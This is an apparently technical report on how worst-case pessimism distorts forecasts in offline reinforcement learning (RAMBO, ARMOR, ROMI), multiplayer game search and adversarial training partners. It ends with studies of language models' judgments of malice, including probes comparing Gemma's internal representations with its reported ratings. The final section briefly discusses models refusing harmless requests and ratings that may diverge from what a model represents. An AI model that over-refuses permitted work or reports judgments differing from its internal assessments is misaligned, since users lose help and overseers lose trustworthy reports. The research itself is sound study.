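NEUBAY has an advantage over CQL for forecasting events because its models predict what happens next as well as the reward. A designer could estimate the chance of an event by counting how many of the 100 models predict it. But for an action missing from the record, this estimate depends mostly on how the networks happen to extrapolate, and averaging their predictions adds no evidence about what the action would do.

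Ni and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for uncertainty where safety is critical. They tested one that lowers the rewards the agent imagines but does not change the models' predicted next states. An agent with this penalty would be more cautious and its Q-values would be too low, but a designer could still get the same event forecasts from its models.

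## Pessimism in a learned world model: RAMBO

RAMBO (Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline reinforcement learning) changes what its world model predicts will happen next, whereas a designer can add a penalty to NEUBAY without changing its models' predictions. In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) train the world model to fit the recorded data and also to make the agent's current policy do badly. Of the methods in this report that learn from data, RAMBO is the one in which payoffs most clearly affect predictions, because its loss function refers to payoffs directly.

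### A loss with two aims

Model-based offline methods learn a world model from recorded data, then let the agent practise inside it. The agent may find actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good, much as Q-learning favours actions with inflated values. To prevent this, Rigter and colleagues start from the maximin rule and treat as plausible every world model that stays close to the best-fitting one on the recorded data.

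Finding the worst model in that set exactly is impractical, so they train a model with parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\lambda V_\phi^\pi - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\log \hat{T}_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\big]$$

- $V_\phi^\pi$ is the expected total reward of the current policy $\pi$ inside the model. Minimising it makes the model's predictions worse for the agent.
- $\hat{T}_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability the model gives to the next state $s'$ and reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The second term averages its logarithm over the record $D$, and the minus sign makes the model fit the data.
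- $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pessimism. If it is zero, this is ordinary model learning.

The second term covers only recorded situations and actions. Elsewhere, the data affect the predictions only through how the neural network generalises, so the first term can push the predictions towards whatever outcomes are worst for the agent.

To lower the policy's value, RAMBO runs the policy in the current model and compares the value of each simulated outcome with what the agent expected from that action. It then adjusts the model to make better-than-expected outcomes less likely and worse-than-expected ones more likely, so it mainly distorts predictions about actions the policy is currently trying.

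RAMBO first trains seven networks in the ordinary way and keeps the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. It then alternates between 1,000 updates to the agent and 1,000 adversarial updates to the model, for 2,000 cycles. The adversarial updates apply to all five networks, so averaging their predictions doesn't recover an undistorted forecast.

### Low states for every untried action

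Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem in which the state and the action are single numbers. Actions range from −1 to 1. The next state depends only on the action, and the reward equals the state. The recorded data cover only actions from −0.3 to 0.3, of which 0.3 gives the best results.

An ordinary model trained on this record predicts that an action near 1 leads to the highest state, and an agent that practises in the model chooses that action. After 15 rounds of RAMBO with $\lambda = 0.03$, the new model still fits the recorded actions accurately, but it predicts low states for all other actions. The agent now chooses an action of about 0.3.

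Nobody has tried an action of 1, so there is no direct evidence for either prediction about it. The ordinary model's prediction comes from extrapolation, and RAMBO's comes from the reward.

These two runs are half of a payoff test, since the data are the same and the prediction changes when the designer adds pessimism. The other half would reverse the reward, making it minus the state. Rigter and colleagues don't report such a run, but the result follows from the loss. High states would then be bad for the agent, so the adversarial term would push the predictions for untried actions up instead of down, even though the recorded states would be the same.

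### How much data it takes to resist the distortion

In the courier example, suppose the courier sabotaged 7.8% of the recorded jobs in which someone relied on it, and the current policy always relies on the courier. If the model stores a separate probability for each action and there is only one job, we can solve for the chance of sabotage $p$ that minimises the loss:

$$p - 0.078 = \frac{\lambda}{d}\,p(1-p)$$

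Here $d$ is the share of all recorded jobs that used the courier. Reversing the payoffs, so that the agent gains from sabotage, changes the sign of the right-hand side.

| Share of recorded jobs that used the courier | $\lambda = 0.0003$ | $\lambda = 0.03$ | $\lambda = 0.03$, payoffs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| 1% | 8.0% | 70% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 10.7% | 97% | 0.3% |
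| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Rigter and colleagues used the first value of $\lambda$ on most benchmarks and the second in their one-dimensional example. The leak is small when there is plenty of data. If there is none, any positive $\lambda$ eventually makes sabotage certain, although real training may stop long before that.

CQL's values could imply a −32% chance of sabotage, which is obviously not a forecast. RAMBO's numbers are all valid probabilities, so a designer who saw only the 97% would have no reason to doubt that it was a forecast.

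The forecast also depends on the agent's current policy. Once the agent stops relying on the courier, the adversarial term stops changing the forecast. Training on any recorded jobs then moves it back towards 7.8%, but if there are none, nothing corrects it.

RAMBO's value estimates also depend on how long it trains. In another small problem, its estimates for unrecorded actions were too high after 5 rounds and pessimistic after 50, because the adversarial updates take time to change the model. Rigter and colleagues consider this gradual change an advantage. They compared RAMBO with COMBO, which keeps an ordinary world model and lowers the learned values from the start, as CQL does. COMBO sometimes settled on a mediocre action, and its average reward over 20 runs was 1.41, against 1.49 for RAMBO. But the gradual change also means that a forecast based on the same evidence can be optimistic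 early in training and pessimistic later.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on 12 sets of recordings of robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On each set, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. RAMBO's scores totaled 826.2, compared with 694.4 without adversarial updates.

The total of 826.2 uses the best of three settings for each set of recordings, chosen by testing the policies in the real environment. The setting with $\lambda = 0$ was the best on 4 of the 12 sets. When they chose the settings without such tests, the total was 785.5. Over all 18 sets, including six from mazes, they list $\lambda = 0$ as the best setting for 8, although every setting scored zero on one of these 8.

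The adversarial updates greatly improved results for some robots and worsened them for others. With five-step simulated sequences, they raised a hopping robot's score from 36.7 to 93.5 on recordings of its earlier training. They lowered a walking robot's score from 85.0 to 62.1 on the same kind of recordings.

These scores measure only how much reward the policy earned, while forecasting depends on how accurately the adversarial model predicts the results of actions outside the record. A model can be wrong about every action the agent avoids and still produce a good policy.

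The strength of the pessimism is also hard to control. Rigter and colleagues found that too small a $\lambda$ had no effect, while too large a $\lambda$ could make training unstable and the learned values extremely negative. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, reran RAMBO with five settings of $\lambda$. On recordings of a running robot, the learned values did not clearly differ between settings of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1, they diverged to very negative numbers. The usual setting of 0.0003 may therefore add very little pessimism to the model's predictions on that problem, although similar values don't prove that the predicted transitions are similar.

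In larger problems, the distortion may be uneven. RAMBO's total score on the six mazes was 67.0, against 303.6 for CQL. Rigter's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), suggests that adversarial training may be too slow on the mazes. They have more than 50 state and action dimensions, compared with about 20 for the other robots, so there are far more predictions to alter. If this is right, some of the model's predictions about untried actions would be pessimistic and others would be ordinary extrapolation, and a designer would find it hard to tell them apart.

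### Penalising rewards instead of changing predictions

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, fit their world models to the data alone. Rigter and colleagues point out that both put the pessimism into the reward. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) write in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* that once uncertainty passes a threshold, MOReL forces the agent into a low-reward state that it can't leave.

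Suppose the learned model gives a 7.8% chance of sabotage, and MOPO applies a penalty of 0.5 for uncertainty about the courier. Relying on the courier is then worth 0.922 − 0.5 = 0.422, so the agent goes alone. Changing the penalty or the payoffs can change this choice but not the 7.8%. The same is true of MOReL if the designer takes the forecast from the learned model rather than from the simulation the agent practises in. In that simulation, a sufficiently uncertain action leads to the artificial bad state, which isn't a prediction about the courier.

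There are two main objections to reward penalties. Rigter and colleagues note that neural networks' estimates of their own uncertainty can be unreliable, and RAMBO doesn't need such estimates. Guo and colleagues object that the penalties can make an agent needlessly cautious. For example, the models might predict different roads for a courier when either road would reach the customer in time. A penalty for disagreement would still discourage the agent from using the courier.

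An agent can avoid this unnecessary caution only by considering the value of each possible outcome. That is a good reason to let payoffs influence the transitions it plans with, but the agent can do that without overwriting its forecasts.

### Biased samples from an unbiased belief

Guo and colleagues show how to keep pessimism separate from prediction. Their method starts with a belief over possible transition models, which in their experiments is a group of equally weighted networks trained in the ordinary way, as in NEUBAY. At each simulated step, the method draws $N$ models from this belief, ranks them by how well the agent would do under each, and uses the $k$th worst to generate the next state. They mostly used $N = 10$ and $k = 2$.

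They prove that this is equivalent to planning with a reweighted belief, which they call the *pessimism-modulated dynamics belief*. In the courier example, if the original belief gives model B a weight of 10%, the reweighted belief gives it 26%, because the second-worst of ten draws is B whenever at least two of the draws are B.

| Model used, out of 10 draws | Weight on model B in planning | Chance of sabotage in planning | Chance of sabotage in the original belief |
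|---|---|---|---|
| Worst ($k = 1$) | 65% | 39.8% | 7.8% |
| Second worst ($k = 2$) | 26% | 17.3% | 7.8% |
| Third worst ($k = 3$) | 7% | 6.1% | 7.8% |

With $k = 3$, the agent plans as if sabotage were less likely than it believes, because it is unlikely to draw a rare model three times. A designer who chose the third-worst draw as a mild form of pessimism would make the agent slightly optimistic here.

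If the payoffs are reversed, model A becomes the bad one, and with $k = 2$ the chance of sabotage used in planning falls from 17.3% to 2.0%. The chance under the original belief stays at 7.8%. Guo and colleagues compare the reweighting to updating a belief when "the evidence comes from the reward function", so using the reweighted belief as a forecast would mean treating payoffs as evidence. The method keeps the original belief, which can still be used for forecasting.

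The pessimistic simulation usually predicts rewards that are too low, as intended. With $k = 2$, a walking robot scored 77.2 in the simulation and 94.2 in reality. But with $k = 3$, the hopping robot scored 106.6 in the simulation and only 90.8 in reality, so even a low-ranked draw doesn't guarantee a cautious reward forecast.

Keeping the original belief doesn't seem to hurt performance. On the 12 sets of robot recordings that both papers used, Guo and colleagues' method scored a total of 958.9, compared with 826.2 for RAMBO. Guo and colleagues used the same settings for every set. The methods differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the unbiased belief caused the improvement. But it is good evidence that a pessimistic agent can do well without a pessimistic world model.

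Rigter's thesis describes 1R2R, a similar method developed after RAMBO. 1R2R approximates a posterior with several networks, draws possible next states from them, and gives more weight to the bad ones when it creates practice data for the agent. It doesn't update the networks adversarially, so a designer can still use them for forecasts.

### When the adversary makes untried actions look good

Training a model against an agent doesn't always make its predictions gloomier. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ARMOR, a method for improving on a policy that someone already uses, the *reference policy*. ARMOR chooses its policy by

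$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M}\ \big[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in model $M$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and the minimum covers models that fit the data well. The adversary therefore looks for a model in which the new policy does badly compared with the reference policy. It can achieve this by lowering the first value or raising the second.

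In the paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1. The data contain only trips to the left, but the reference policy always goes right. If the agent plans to go left, the adversary picks a model in which going right reaches the large reward, because that is where the agent does worst relative to the reference policy. The agent's best response is to copy the reference policy and go right.

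The model's prediction about going right is correct here, but it isn't based on evidence. If a wall blocked the way to the right, the record would be the same, and the adversary would still predict an open path. The agent would then give up the 0.1 on the left for nothing. This is consistent with ARMOR's guarantee, which is only that the agent will do at least as well as the reference policy if the true model is among those that fit the data well.

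ARMOR's forecasts can therefore change with the reference policy as well as with the payoffs. If the reference policy always went left, predicting a large reward on the right would not help the adversary. In contrast, whenever the agent tried going right, RAMBO would tend to predict that it leads somewhere bad.

ARMOR uses a single network as its world model. Bhardwaj and colleagues first train it on the record for 100,000 steps, then adversarially for a million more, so the final network no longer gives an ordinary forecast.

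### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have mostly tried to make adversarial training more stable, not to separate it from prediction. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ROMBRL, which limits how far the adversarial model may depart from an ordinary model fitted to the record and adjusts $\lambda$ during training to enforce the limit. Unlike RAMBO, ROMBRL also lets the agent account for how the adversarial model will respond to changes in the agent's policy.

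ROMBRL's limit is an average over recorded situations and actions, so predictions about any others can still be distorted as they are in RAMBO. But the method defines the limit relative to an ordinary model, which a designer can keep and use for forecasts.

Chen and colleagues also have a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on gaps in the recorded data. They found that small random disturbances, with a standard deviation of 5% of each change in state, significantly lowered the scores of several leading offline methods. An agent trained in an adversarial model may cope better with such disturbances. If so, the distorted predictions are useful for training even when the actions are familiar, though not as forecasts.

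Qiao and colleagues designed ROMI to avoid the instability they found in RAMBO. For each recorded transition, ROMI searches the states within a distance $\xi$ of the actual next state for the one with the lowest value to the agent. It then adjusts how much each recorded transition counts in training, so that the model predicts states with about the same value as those lowest-value states. A larger $\xi$ makes the agent more pessimistic. Training remained stable for $\xi$ from 0.01 to 10, and Q-values consistently fell as $\xi$ increased.

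ROMI scored a total of 953.5 on the 12 sets of robot recordings, compared with 804.1 for RAMBO in the same study. But ROMI's weighting can distort predictions about recorded actions too. Suppose the record contains 1,000 courier jobs, 78 of them sabotaged. If the training counted each sabotage twice, the model would predict a sabotage rate of 14.5% instead of 7.8%, and recording more jobs with the same sabotage rate wouldn't reduce the error. ROMI doesn't include a second model without this bias.

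Qiao and colleagues measured prediction error on two sets of recordings, comparing ROMI with a version that trained the model directly towards low-value states, without the weighted fit to the data. ROMI's predictions were more accurate over simulated sequences of various lengths. This suggests that a model trained only to get the value right can become worse at predicting what happens next. But both versions were pessimistic, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pessimism itself reduces accuracy.

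A designer using RAMBO or ARMOR can easily keep an undistorted model by saving a copy of the networks before adversarial training starts. The agent can then practise in the adversarial version, and people can take forecasts from the copy. Rigter and colleagues also suggest using adversarial models to show people imagined worst-case sequences of events, which would be a good use of the adversarial version if it were clearly labelled as distorted.

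The saved copy would pass the payoff test, but like NEUBAY's networks, it could only extrapolate about untried actions. A designer should therefore report the saved networks' average forecast along with how much they disagree, and distrust even close agreement about actions unlike any in the record.

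## Game programs that treat every other player as an enemy

Some game programs predict that the other players will choose whichever moves hurt the program most. RAMBO's world model also predicts bad outcomes, but it doesn't assume that anyone wants to cause them. The programs' prediction is usually accurate in games with two players, but often false when there are more.

### From two players to three

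Traditional chess programs use *minimax search*. The program builds a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and its opponent will choose the lowest. This assumption isn't pessimistic in a two-player zero-sum game, because the opponent gains exactly what the program loses. Changing the program's payoffs also changes the opponent's, so the program's own payoffs are evidence about the opponent's next move.

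Minimax can still misjudge a weak opponent. Sturtevant's *Multi-Player Games* (2003) gives the example of the checkers program Chinook, which might have to choose between two moves that both lead to a draw against perfect play. Most people would see how to draw after one move but not after the other, yet minimax rates the moves equally because it assumes the opponent never makes mistakes.

In a three-player game, one player's loss isn't necessarily a given rival's gain. The *max-n* algorithm, published by Luckhardt and Irani in 1986, gives each position a separate score for every player and assumes that all players maximise their own. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) describes a simpler method, the *paranoid* algorithm, which treats all the other players as a coalition against the program and so reduces the game to two players.

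Suppose a program can take a sure 5 points or make another player an offer. If that player accepts, the program gets 9 and the other player gets 8. If the player refuses, the program gets 1 and the other player gets 2. A program using max-n predicts that the other player will accept, because 8 is more than 2, so it makes the offer. A program using paranoid search predicts that the other player will refuse, giving up 6 points to hurt the program, so it takes the 5.

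If we swap the program's two payoffs, so that it gets 1 if the other player accepts and 9 if they refuse, paranoid search now predicts acceptance, although the other player's payoffs haven't changed. Max-n predicts acceptance in both cases. If the other player cares only about their own points, the paranoid forecast fails the payoff test.

The original offer's paranoid value of 1 is still a correct lower bound on what the program will get. Sturtevant points out that such a guarantee can be useful, for example to a player who only needs to stay under 10 penalty points to win.

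A refusal would make sense if the other player cared only about finishing ahead of the program, because they would then prefer winning 2–1 to losing 9–8. The accuracy of the hostile forecast therefore depends on what the other player wants, which the program can't work out from its own payoffs alone.

Sturtevant gives an extreme example of this false forecast from three-player Hearts, where players try to avoid points. Each heart is worth one point and the queen of spades is worth 13. In the example, the program leads the queen of spades. The next player holds the ace and the two of spades, and the third player's only spade is the king. The natural reply is the two, because the third player's king then takes the queen, and that player eventually gets all 19 remaining points. Paranoid search instead predicts that the second player will play the ace, accepting 13 points in order to lead low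 clubs and make the program take 6. If another play would give the program a certain 5 points, it would choose that play, although most people would risk the 6.

Max-n has a different weakness. It has to guess which move a player will choose when two are equally good for that player, and Sturtevant proves that a wrong guess can make the program's estimate of its own score wrong by any amount. He found it effective to assume that opponents break ties against the program. The program is then pessimistic only about ties, and no longer predicts that opponents will lower their own scores to hurt it.

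### Why paranoid search can still win

Paranoid search has a large practical advantage because it can skip more of the tree. Suppose the program has already found the sure 5 and is considering the offer. If the first reply it examines is the refusal, worth 1, it can stop there, because a hostile player would hold the program to 1 or less and the offer can't beat 5. Max-n has to examine the acceptance too, because the other player might prefer it.

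This kind of shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*. If each player has $b$ possible moves and the program looks $d$ moves ahead, a full search examines about $b^d$ final positions. With $n$ players, paranoid search can reduce this at best to about

$$b^{\,d(n-1)/n}$$

In a three-player game with 25 possible moves per turn, the number of positions a program must examine to look six moves ahead falls from 244 million with max-n without pruning to about 391,000 with a paranoid program. With the same amount of computing, the paranoid program can look up to 50% further ahead. With six players, that limit falls to 20%.

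Sturtevant had the two methods play each other in several games. The table gives the share of three-player games that paranoid programs won.

| Game | Both search equally deep | Both examine equally many positions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese checkers (small board) | 56.5% | 60.6% |
| Abalone | 42% | 63% |

In Abalone, players push each other's pieces off a board, and two can easily gang up on the third. Paranoid search lost there when all the programs searched to the same depth, so its wins with equal computing came from looking further ahead. In Chinese checkers it won even at equal depth, so those wins didn't depend on looking further ahead. Sturtevant suggests that paranoid search does best when opponents can't collaborate effectively. The false assumption that they are all working against the program then changes few of its decisions.

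Collaboration is easier in card games. In three-player Hearts with all cards visible, max-n averaged 8.22 penalty points per hand and paranoid search 8.82. Max-n had been losing to paranoid search until Sturtevant gave it a better pruning method. When the programs had to guess the hidden cards by sampling possible deals, max-n averaged 6.43 points and paranoid search 10.92. In Spades with visible cards, the two were nearly equal.

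Sturtevant argues that a deeper paranoid search gains less because it finds more ways for the other players to collude, though he never found that the extra depth made it play worse. All these results measure how well the programs played, not how accurately they predicted the other players' moves.

Later work also suggests that much of paranoid search's advantage comes from pruning. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022) cites earlier studies in which paranoid search beat max-n in four-player chess, but max-n did better within Monte Carlo tree search in three-player Chinese checkers. Monte Carlo tree search explores promising moves using simulated games and doesn't depend on alpha-beta pruning.

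*Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) introduced a version of max-n that keeps extending the most promising line of play instead of searching every line to the same depth. Across eight games, with 10 seconds per move, it performed better on average than paranoid search and the other main methods. A program can therefore look far ahead without assuming that everyone is hostile. But Cohen-Solal cautions that max-n's assumption that players only want to score highly isn't exactly right either, because they usually want to outscore their opponents.

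### Changing the forecast with the score

In games with a single winner, the other players have good reason to attack whoever is far ahead. *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games* (Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus, 2009) introduces MP-Mix, a program that accounts for this by choosing its search method before each move. If it leads by more than a set margin, it uses paranoid search. If another player leads by more than a set margin, it looks for the move that hurts the leader most. Otherwise it uses max-n.

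The experiment with the board game Risk consisted of 750 games, each with two MP-Mix players, two paranoid players and two max-n players. With the best margin tested, the MP-Mix players won 43% of the games, the paranoid players 30% and the max-n players 27%. MP-Mix used only the defensive switch in these games.

MP-Mix's forecasts depend on its own score, which doesn't distort them if opponents really do turn on the leader. However, Zuckerman and colleagues chose the margins by how often the program won, and a margin that wins games may not match the lead at which opponents become hostile.

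In one Hearts experiment, a program that became paranoid, treating every other player as an enemy, only when it was ahead played against three max-n programs, which pursue their own scores and never form a coalition. It won about 28% of 500 tournaments, compared with about 23% for a max-n program in the same seat. The gap is small enough that chance could explain it. If the gap is real, predicting hostility helped the leader even though the prediction was false, perhaps because a leader benefits from playing safe whatever the others intend.

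### A separate model of the opponent

To play cautiously, MP-Mix still has to predict that the other players will be hostile. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling avoid this in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007) with a method called *restricted Nash response*. They tested it on two-player Texas Hold'em poker, where opponents want the program to lose but often play badly. A program can win more by exploiting their mistakes, but it risks heavy losses if its model of them is wrong.

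The method starts with a fixed opponent model, $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$, and chooses the program's strategy $\sigma$ by

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \Big[\,p\,u(\sigma, \sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma, \sigma')\Big]$$

where $u$ is the program's expected winnings, $\sigma'$ is any strategy the opponent could use, and $p$ is the weight on the model. With $p = 1$, the program trusts the model completely. With $p = 0$, it ignores the model and plays for the best guaranteed result.

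If the model predicts that the earlier offer will be accepted, this formula values the offer at $9p + (1-p) = 1 + 8p$. The program makes the offer if $p$ is above 0.5 and takes the sure 5 if it is below. The model predicts acceptance in both cases, so the designer can lower $p$ to make the program more cautious without changing the forecast.

Johanson and colleagues built their models by watching each opponent play, typically for 5 million hands, and counting how often it folded, called or raised in each kind of situation. They got the best results when the opponent played against a simple program that called and raised at random, because this produced a wide range of situations, including ones that sensible play would rarely reach. Watching the opponent play against itself took considerably more hands. For situations that never came up, they had no evidence and assumed the opponent would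 call.

The table shows average winnings per hand, in thousandths of a small bet, for strategies based on models of two programs, PsOpti4 (strong) and A60 (weak). A player who always folds loses 750 per hand.

| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Same strategy, average against eight programs | Against A60 | Same strategy, average against eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the model completely | 137 | −129 | 2,170 | −142 |
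| Restricted Nash response | 85 | 43 | 582 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium play, no model | 36 | 56 | 93 | 56 |

Trusting the model won the most against the opponent it described but lost money on average across opponents. Restricted Nash response won less against that opponent but made money on average. Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ so that the strategy's worst-case loss was about 100 in a simplified version of poker. They also proved that no strategy with the same limit on its worst-case loss does better against the model.

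The weight $1-p$ isn't a forecast that the opponent will behave in the most damaging way. Someone who thinks the model is wrong a quarter of the time should expect a range of other behaviour in those cases, most of it less damaging.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies teams in which one member may have malfunctioned or come under an attacker's control. Each agent uses Bayes' rule to update its probability that a given teammate is hostile as evidence comes in, and assumes the worst only of hostile teammates. If the player who receives the offer has a 10% chance of being hostile and a 90% chance of following self-interest, the offer is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. The program makes the offer and forecasts a 10% chance of refusal.

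Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for treating every teammate as a possible enemy, because an attacker is unlikely to control them all. They prove that their approach eventually does at least as well as those methods, but the proof relies on the agents' beliefs converging to the truth. A hostile teammate could delay that convergence by cooperating until an important moment.

### Training partners that sabotage the game

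Programs can also learn to expect hostility from the partners they train with. In two-player zero-sum games, designers often improve an agent by training it against an adversary that looks for its weaknesses. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show that this fails in cooperative games because the easiest way for the adversary to lower the agent's score is to sabotage their shared task. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with two earlier adversarial methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners couldn't finish a dish.

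An agent can't learn to cooperate with such a partner because nothing the agent does makes a difference. To fix this, Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary's policy to be the best response to at least one policy its partner might have. The adversary can still be awkward, but its behaviour has to make sense with some partner. The researchers tested this in a game where two agents earn rewards for collecting coins of the same colour but can't see each other's positions.

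| How the agent trained | Score with sensible partners chosen to lower its score | Score with partners that another agent handles well but it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Against an unrestricted adversary | 0 | 0 |
| Against a restricted adversary | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With copies of itself | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The agent that trained against an unrestricted adversary scored zero even with partners that weren't trying to sabotage the game. This doesn't prove that the agent expected sabotage, because these agents learn a policy and don't state a forecast of their partner's next move, which a language model can do. The agent may have learned nothing useful. A model trained on the same games to predict the partner's moves would correctly predict sabotage by the training partner, but would wrongly expect it from the later partners too.

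The restriction also makes the adversary better at finding real weaknesses. One Overcooked agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a restricted adversary. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, and the adversary moved anticlockwise.

However, a player who plans to refuse the earlier offer would still satisfy the restriction, because the player loses nothing by planning to refuse if the program never makes the offer. To rule out such threats, the player's replies would also have to make sense in situations that the program avoids.

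In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) limit the adversary differently. They train a model that imitates many cooperative partners, then freeze it. The adversary can only choose which of these partners the agent meets. Even so, an adversary that only minimised the score tended to choose useless partners, such as one that stood still in a corner.

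One alternative is to have the adversary choose partners that maximise *regret*, here the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the agent. A partner that stands still does badly with everyone, so choosing it produces little regret. The adversary does best by finding competent partners that the agent hasn't learned to work with. In a study with 40 people, an agent trained this way scored 38% higher than the previous best method on the harder of two Overcooked layouts. On the easier one, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

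Training partners can also be too cooperative. *ROTATE* (2025), which also uses regret to create training partners, found that agents trained with the most cooperative partners scored highest during training, but agents trained with moderately cooperative partners did best with new ones.

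## Language models judging whether people mean harm

Paranoid search predicts that other players are hostile because programmers build that assumption into it, whereas a language model learns what people are like from huge amounts of text. Developers then train the model to be cautious, partly by rewarding it for refusing requests that could lead to harm. Language models don't run an explicit maximin rule, so evidence about them bears on worst-case planning only by analogy. That evidence can suggest whether training a system to act cautiously also makes it more likely to judge people hostile.

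If planning for the worst case distorted a model's predictions, cautious models should attribute more malice to people than other people do, and they should refuse harmless requests because they wrongly believe the user means harm. Recent experiments contradict the first prediction and give mixed evidence on the second.

### Why a doctor reported a colleague

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models to judge a whistleblower. In their scenario, Dr Bauer learns that Dr Schmitt, a colleague at the same clinic, is billing an insurer for services that nobody provided. Dr Bauer either tells no one or informs the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The statements cover duty, concern for others, self-interest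 and intent to harm.

Wu and Shi compared the answers of 867 people, from two earlier samples, with those of Google's open model Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). Each model answered as 200 simulated people per version of the story. The table shows how far the models' average ratings were from the human averages when Dr Bauer reported the fraud.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Claude models |
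|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.47 to 0.97 lower | 0.08 to 1.71 lower |
| Self-interest | 0.87 to 1.24 lower | 0.10 to 1.46 lower |
| Concern for others | 0.87 to 1.16 higher | 0.59 to 1.59 higher |
| Duty | From 0.08 lower to 1.36 higher | Within 0.4, but 0.47 to 1.21 higher for the newspaper |

Five older models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta had much the same profile in Wu and Shi's previous work. The models' ratings aren't always charitable, though. When Dr Bauer stayed silent, Gemma gave lower ratings than people did for all four motives, including duty and concern for others. Like people, it rated intent to harm highest when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper.

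The gap was wider when nobody suggested any motives. In an earlier study, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and wrote in their own words why he acted as he did. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete a sentence about Stephan's reasons 100 times for each version of the story, then counted the answers that mentioned wanting to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

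| Who answered | Share naming a hostile motive |
|---|---|
| People | 8.5% to 16.3% |
| Gemma | 0% to 1% |
| Gemma, with an added sentence about Stephan moving an armchair | 0% to 7% |
| Gemma, with an added sentence giving Stephan a grudge | 55% to 93% |

A grudge is evidence about someone's motives, so Gemma was right to change its answer. It is harder to tell whether the change was the right size, because no people read the version with the grudge. Gemma may underestimate malice when the story gives no reason for it and overestimate malice when the story gives one.

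The models' lower ratings also aren't clearly mistaken. Dr Bauer and Stephan are fictional, so there are no true motives to compare the answers with. People's judgments aren't a reliable standard either. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trust experiment, participants greatly underestimated how many strangers would share the money. A model that gives lower ratings of malice than people do could therefore be more accurate.

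### What the model represents and what it reports

Gemma could have given low ratings for malice because it predicted little malice, or because it was trained not to accuse people. In the second case, the ratings would understate the malice Gemma predicted. This is possible because reporting a forecast is an action, separate from the forecast itself.

To find out, Wu and Shi used *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate from a network's internal activity how strongly it represents something. They trained one probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the sentence stating why the person acted. They then read Gemma's internal state just before it gave its rating, and put both measurements on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

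| Motive | Compliance office: internal | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: internal | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

For intent to harm and self-interest, Gemma's internal readings were low, and the differences from its ratings were small enough to be due to chance. The ratings therefore don't seem to understate how much malice Gemma represents internally. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were well above the internal readings.

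The probe for intent to harm seems able to detect malice, which makes its low reading more informative. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and Gemma's rating by 0.20. The probe for self-interest was less convincing. When the story made the two doctors rivals for a job, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 but the internal reading rose by only 0.03, so the rating must have depended on something the probe missed.

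Wu and Shi also directly strengthened Gemma's internal representation of intent to harm, which raised its ratings of both intent to harm and self-interest to about the human level. This is good evidence that the representation influences the ratings. A designer can correct a model's inflated ratings by comparing them with human answers, but this won't make the model recognize malice that it doesn't represent.

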